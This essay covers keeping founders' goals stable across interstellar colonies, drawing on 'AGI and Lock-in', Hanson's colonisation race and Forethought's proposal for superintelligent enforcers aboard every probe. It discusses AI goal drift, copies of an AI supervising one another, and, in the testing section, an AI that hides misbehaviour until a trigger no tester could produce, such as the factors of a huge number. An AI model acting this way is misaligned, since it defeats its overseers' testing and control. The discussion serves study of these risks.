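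Only the prime minister who wrote the letters knows their contents. UK Defence Journal, citing a 2008 BBC radio documentary, says the likely options are to tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement or, if possible, to come under American or Australian command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that the Ministry of Defence says it keeps a letter only until a later one replaces it.

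"Retaliate" is a conditional order, "use your own judgement" is full delegation, and an instruction to join an ally gives the commander a new principal. In each case, the commander has to decide whether the government has really gone. One reported sign was silence on BBC Radio 4's long-wave frequency, but a transmitter can fail for other reasons. The letter may also be out of date, because a submarine at sea when the government changes still carries the old prime minister's instructions. Nobody could punish a commander who ignored the letter.

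The letters are practical because they settle a single question. Colonists would face new questions for centuries, and their founders could not write a letter about each one.

### How to copy a goal exactly

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could make the strategy work for far longer. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that people could use it to build institutions that faithfully pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They don't claim that anyone is likely to do so.

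A written law gives little guidance on cases its author never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues would store the goal as a whole mind, either an AI or a computer emulation of a human brain, and ask it about each new case. An AI that had discussed hundreds of difficult examples with the founders could judge, for instance, whether a new way of voting still counted as democracy.

The mind would be digital, so machines could copy it without error. The simplest way to preserve it is to keep several copies and correct them by majority vote. Suppose the mind takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and each bit in each copy independently has a one in a million chance of flipping each year. At the end of each year, a machine compares the copies and repairs them.

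| Copies | Wrong bits that survive the repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million a year |
| 3 | 24 a year |
| 5 | 1 in about 12,500 years |
| 7 | 1 in about 3.6 billion years |

Engineers have codes that need much less storage than this. Error correction also works for calculation, and a job of w steps grows only to about w × log(w) steps. But the errors have to be independent. A meteorite that hits one computer destroys everything in it, so the institution would keep its copies far apart.

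Copying goals accurately matters most when colonies found further colonies. A line of settlements ten light years apart would cross the Milky Way in about 8,700 steps. If each founding had a one in a thousand chance of altering the goals, about one line in 6,000 would reach the far side with the original goals. If the chance were one in a million, more than 99 per cent would.

### Goals that change through learning

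Error correction keeps stored data intact, but it does not stop an AI from changing as it learns, and an AI that runs a colony has to learn. Humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so new experience can alter those values. The same could happen to AI systems if they are built this way. A goal can also shift when the concepts it depends on change. An AI told to protect people might meet beings that are part human and part machine, and have to decide whether they count as people.

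Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences. An AI whose job needs little memory could return to its original, well-tested state every day. For a hard new question, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind and give them the evidence in different orders. If the verdict changed with the order, something other than the goal would be influencing it. Copies with less experience could supervise those with more, and block any catastrophic action without understanding everything the others had learned.

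Majority votes would deal with random drift. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have drifted is only about 0.03 per cent.

A very cautious institution could go further and keep its AI systems away from any argument that seemed to unsettle them. It could even halt philosophy, or all technological progress. The goals would then survive partly because nobody examined them. Resetting and testing AI systems in these ways might also be cruel if they have feelings, a problem Finnveden and colleagues raise but leave aside.

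The ruler could tolerate some drift in the governor's goals. Suppose the governor in the garrison model leaves for Proxima with exactly the ruler's goals, and his goals then drift randomly by 5 men in a typical month. He would still do better than orders from Earth for about 850 years. By then, the gap between his goals and the ruler's would reach about 500 men, which is the typical error of those orders.

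A distant colony can't rely on one of the better safeguards, a central interpreter of the ruler's goals. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with a complicated goal would do best to have one such interpreter and to build its other AI systems to do what the interpreter wanted. An AI in doubt would then ask it. A colony that waits decades for answers has to carry its own copy of the interpreter, and the copies could begin to interpret the goal differently as conditions in their colonies diverged. The founders could set a procedure in advance for settling such differences between separated branches that later meet. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't specify that procedure, and the branches would also have to agree on how it applied.

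Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing goals and resisting disruption solid. They are less sure that people can give AI the right goals and keep them from drifting, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, where it could simply stop changing. Setting aside a possible encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They treat a lower estimate, a probability of at least 20 per cent that this is feasible, as fairly robust.

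### Would faithful colonists lose the race?

Colonists who keep their founder's goals might still lose to others who care only about spreading. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes a wave of colonisation in which "seeds" settle around stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. If nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, only colonists who keep the highest possible average speed will stay near the front, so the founders' wishes have little effect on what happens there. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that no aliens are in the way, so only nature and other colonists can hold the wave back.

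According to an argument published online in 2012, there would be such a race, but richer goals would not lose it. In its example, one civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another wants only to expand. The first can also concentrate on expanding until the last reachable galaxies have been claimed, and then turn to making lives happy. Its probes would have to carry extra instructions, but these might add only a billionth to a probe's data, because every probe already needs an AI, star charts and a vast technical library. Most of a probe's mass would be fuel, shielding and machinery, so the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

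The expansion of space limits the distance to some billions of light years. Within that limit, ordinary accidents would matter far more than a trillionth, though even a trillionth would eventually be too much in an endless universe.

One reader agreed, as long as the colonists had the foresight and self-control to compete as hard as everyone else and stop only when it no longer mattered. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader pointed out that colonists might have to use everything they had to defend captured stars.

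The trillionth covers only the handicap of carrying the goals. Acting on them during the race could be a much larger handicap. If consulting fresh copies or sparing inhabited planets slowed the faithful colonists by 1 per cent, their rivals would be 100 million light years ahead after the same 10 billion light years. That lead is more than a thousand times the width of the Milky Way. The argument works best for goals that can wait until the race is over.

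### An enforcer on every probe

Hanson's race depends on nobody being able to enforce property rights. In August 2026 Forethought, a research organisation, proposed enforcing them by putting a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves the solar system. It calls this AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect property, enforce contracts and defend its people.

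The idea comes from the space governance supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to jointly control AI development, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved space settlement to an epilogue and the supplement because they feared auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. The supplement proposes the enforcer mainly to stop colonists from seizing resources that belong to others.

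Forethought also wants it to stop colonists from wasting whole stars on racing for new territory, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that might destroy the other colonies. One danger of that last kind is false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy all particles in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's argument that there is about a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately. Neither punishment nor a warning would help, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the news of it.

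The enforcer would have to stay more powerful than everyone else in its colony. It would monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligence, and it or a trusted delegate would check how people used their computers. It would stop any probe from leaving unless the probe carried a copy of the enforcer, so the rules would spread as far as the colonists did. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

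They could also ask the enforcers to guarantee contracts. Suppose somebody on Earth and somebody in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to spend resources on what the other values. If the partner in Andromeda cheats, the one on Earth will keep their promise for at least two million years before finding out. An enforcer at each end would prevent either partner from cheating.

Probes that are slow or cannot copy themselves could safely leave without an enforcer. But the first probe that could win a race to colonize the stars must carry one, because an enforcer sent later might never catch up, or might arrive to find the colonists stronger than it is.

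Forethought admits the plan has serious drawbacks. The founders might lock in a bad code. If they made it too broad or too hard to change, it could block moral progress, and if they made it too narrow or too easy to change, rogue colonists would get around it or rewrite it. Some people would also find life less free under such extensive surveillance. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless designers could guarantee that the AI enforced only the narrow code. It suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of contact, because a disaster in one could no longer reach the others. Suffering could still occur within a galaxy.

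An enforcer of property rights also preserves whatever distribution of property it starts with. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario's epilogue lets people sell their claims to space, so those who were rich before AGI could end up owning galaxies forever. It favours forbidding such sales, or allocating only the nearest thousand light years at first and deciding about each further shell later. The supplement itself considers releasing a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. Later rounds would keep some choices open, but they would reintroduce the delay. An enforcer a thousand light years out would have to make settlers there wait for a decision that arrived a thousand years after the centre made it.

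### A flaw in every copy

Identical enforcers would share every bug, and each would hold overwhelming power in its own star system. A majority vote among them would not protect against this, because they would all make the same mistake.

One remedy is to build enforcers to different designs that follow the same code. Forethought points out that this raises the chance that at least one design is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every colony fails. With a hundred designs, it is practically impossible for every colony to fail, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one design does. Using many designs is better if a failed enforcer harms only its own colony. If one failure could set off vacuum decay, a single design is safer, because the chance of disaster is 1 per cent instead of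 63 per cent.

Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures, over all colonies and the whole future, should be far below one. For a hundred billion star systems to have an expected total of 0.01 failures, each enforcer's chance of ever failing must be at most one in ten trillion. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software may one day make enforcers that reliable.

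Testing would find some of the flaws before departure. The builders could run an AI through many simulated crises and use tools that show what it is thinking. But as Finnveden and colleagues explain, an AI that wanted to misbehave could wait for a situation that no tester could produce, such as being shown the factors of a huge number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to work out. A thousand years of life in a real colony could be another such situation. Fresh copies of the AI could supervise it whenever something unprecedented happened, though they might have the same flaw.

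A reader of Forethought's proposal suggested running a trial inside the solar system before giving everybody a share of the universe. A government would increase everybody's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat this about seven more times before anyone left. Radio could still carry corrections within hours. The trial would reveal faults that appear as people grow richer, but not those that appear only after centuries without contact.

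### Orders that arrive late, out of order or forged

Under Forethought's proposal, the enforcers would accept updates from legitimate authorities after departure, for example when people voted for a new prohibition or somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe. Forethought expects few such discoveries, because most of the science would be complete before the probes left.

A vote run from the centre of the Milky Way would take about 131,000 years. A warning about a discovery only has to travel one way, but a colony a thousand light years away might make the same discovery long before the warning arrived. Readers of the *AI 2040* scenario worried that people could clone themselves to claim larger shares of space, and cloning would also let them gain votes in an election.

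Messages sent from one capital by one route arrive in the order they were sent, because nothing overtakes light. With two authorities, the order can differ from place to place. Suppose two authorities 40 light years apart issue contradictory rules in the same year. A colony beside the first authority hears its rule at once and the other 40 years later, while a colony beside the second hears them in the opposite order. If each colony's enforcer obeys whichever rule arrived last, the colonies will permanently follow contradictory rules. Dating the messages and agreeing on a fixed way to break ties would prevent this permanent split, but the colonies would still disagree for the first 40 years.

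Enforcers could detect most forgeries with digital signatures, which let a receiver check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. If somebody stole the key and the capital took a month to notice, the false order would reach every colony a month before the warning. The enforcers could guard against this by waiting ten years before obeying any update, and dropping it if a cancellation arrived first. Ten years would be long enough at any distance, because the order and the cancellation travel at the same speed. But a thief with the key could also cancel every genuine update.

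A signature does not help if a tyrant takes over the capital and holds the real signing key. An enforcer that could refuse orders from an illegitimate government would have to decide which governments were legitimate. It would then have the discretion of a Spanish official who formally obeyed an order without carrying it out, but no equivalent of the Council of the Indies could dismiss it.

### Do shared goals amount to rule?

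Suppose a founder sends out a thousand colonies, all of which keep its goals perfectly, and 500 years later the founder changes its mind. Colonies that accept updates will change once the message arrives. Colonies that are out of reach, or that have instructions to refuse changes, will carry on as before. The founder decided what would happen in those colonies but no longer controls them, like someone who has put money in a trust and kept no right to amend its rules.

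The gap can therefore also open because the centre changes. While error correction holds the colonies to the founding goals, people at home may go on arguing, learning and voting, until the distant enforcers are upholding laws that nobody on Earth supports. An online essay on coordination at these distances concludes that a civilisation must either freeze its core values or stay close enough together for its parts to compare and adjust them from time to time. For a colony at the nearest star, the essay suggests making these adjustments about once a century.

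Forethought's enforcers would partly fit Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a single agency that decides at the highest level. They would all give the same answer about whether to allow torture, because the answer depends on the code they share and hardly at all on local news. For questions like that, it is reasonable to count them as one agency in many places. Each could also defeat any rival within its own star system.

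Enforcers with the same goals would not act as one agency when a decision depends on recent events. If a hostile alien fleet approached ten neighbouring systems, the enforcer in each system would have different news, and they could not agree on a joint defence until messages had travelled between them. No government could raise taxes from all ten systems in time to win an unexpected war. Finnveden and colleagues call the preservation of goals under these conditions "lock-in". This term fits better than "singleton" because lock-in requires only that the goals last.

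A singleton might still be needed at the start, because only an authority with effective control of the whole solar system could make every probe carry an enforcer and stop any that tried to leave without one. That authority could permanently forbid the colonies from doing certain things, but it couldn't decide how they would respond to anything it had failed to foresee.
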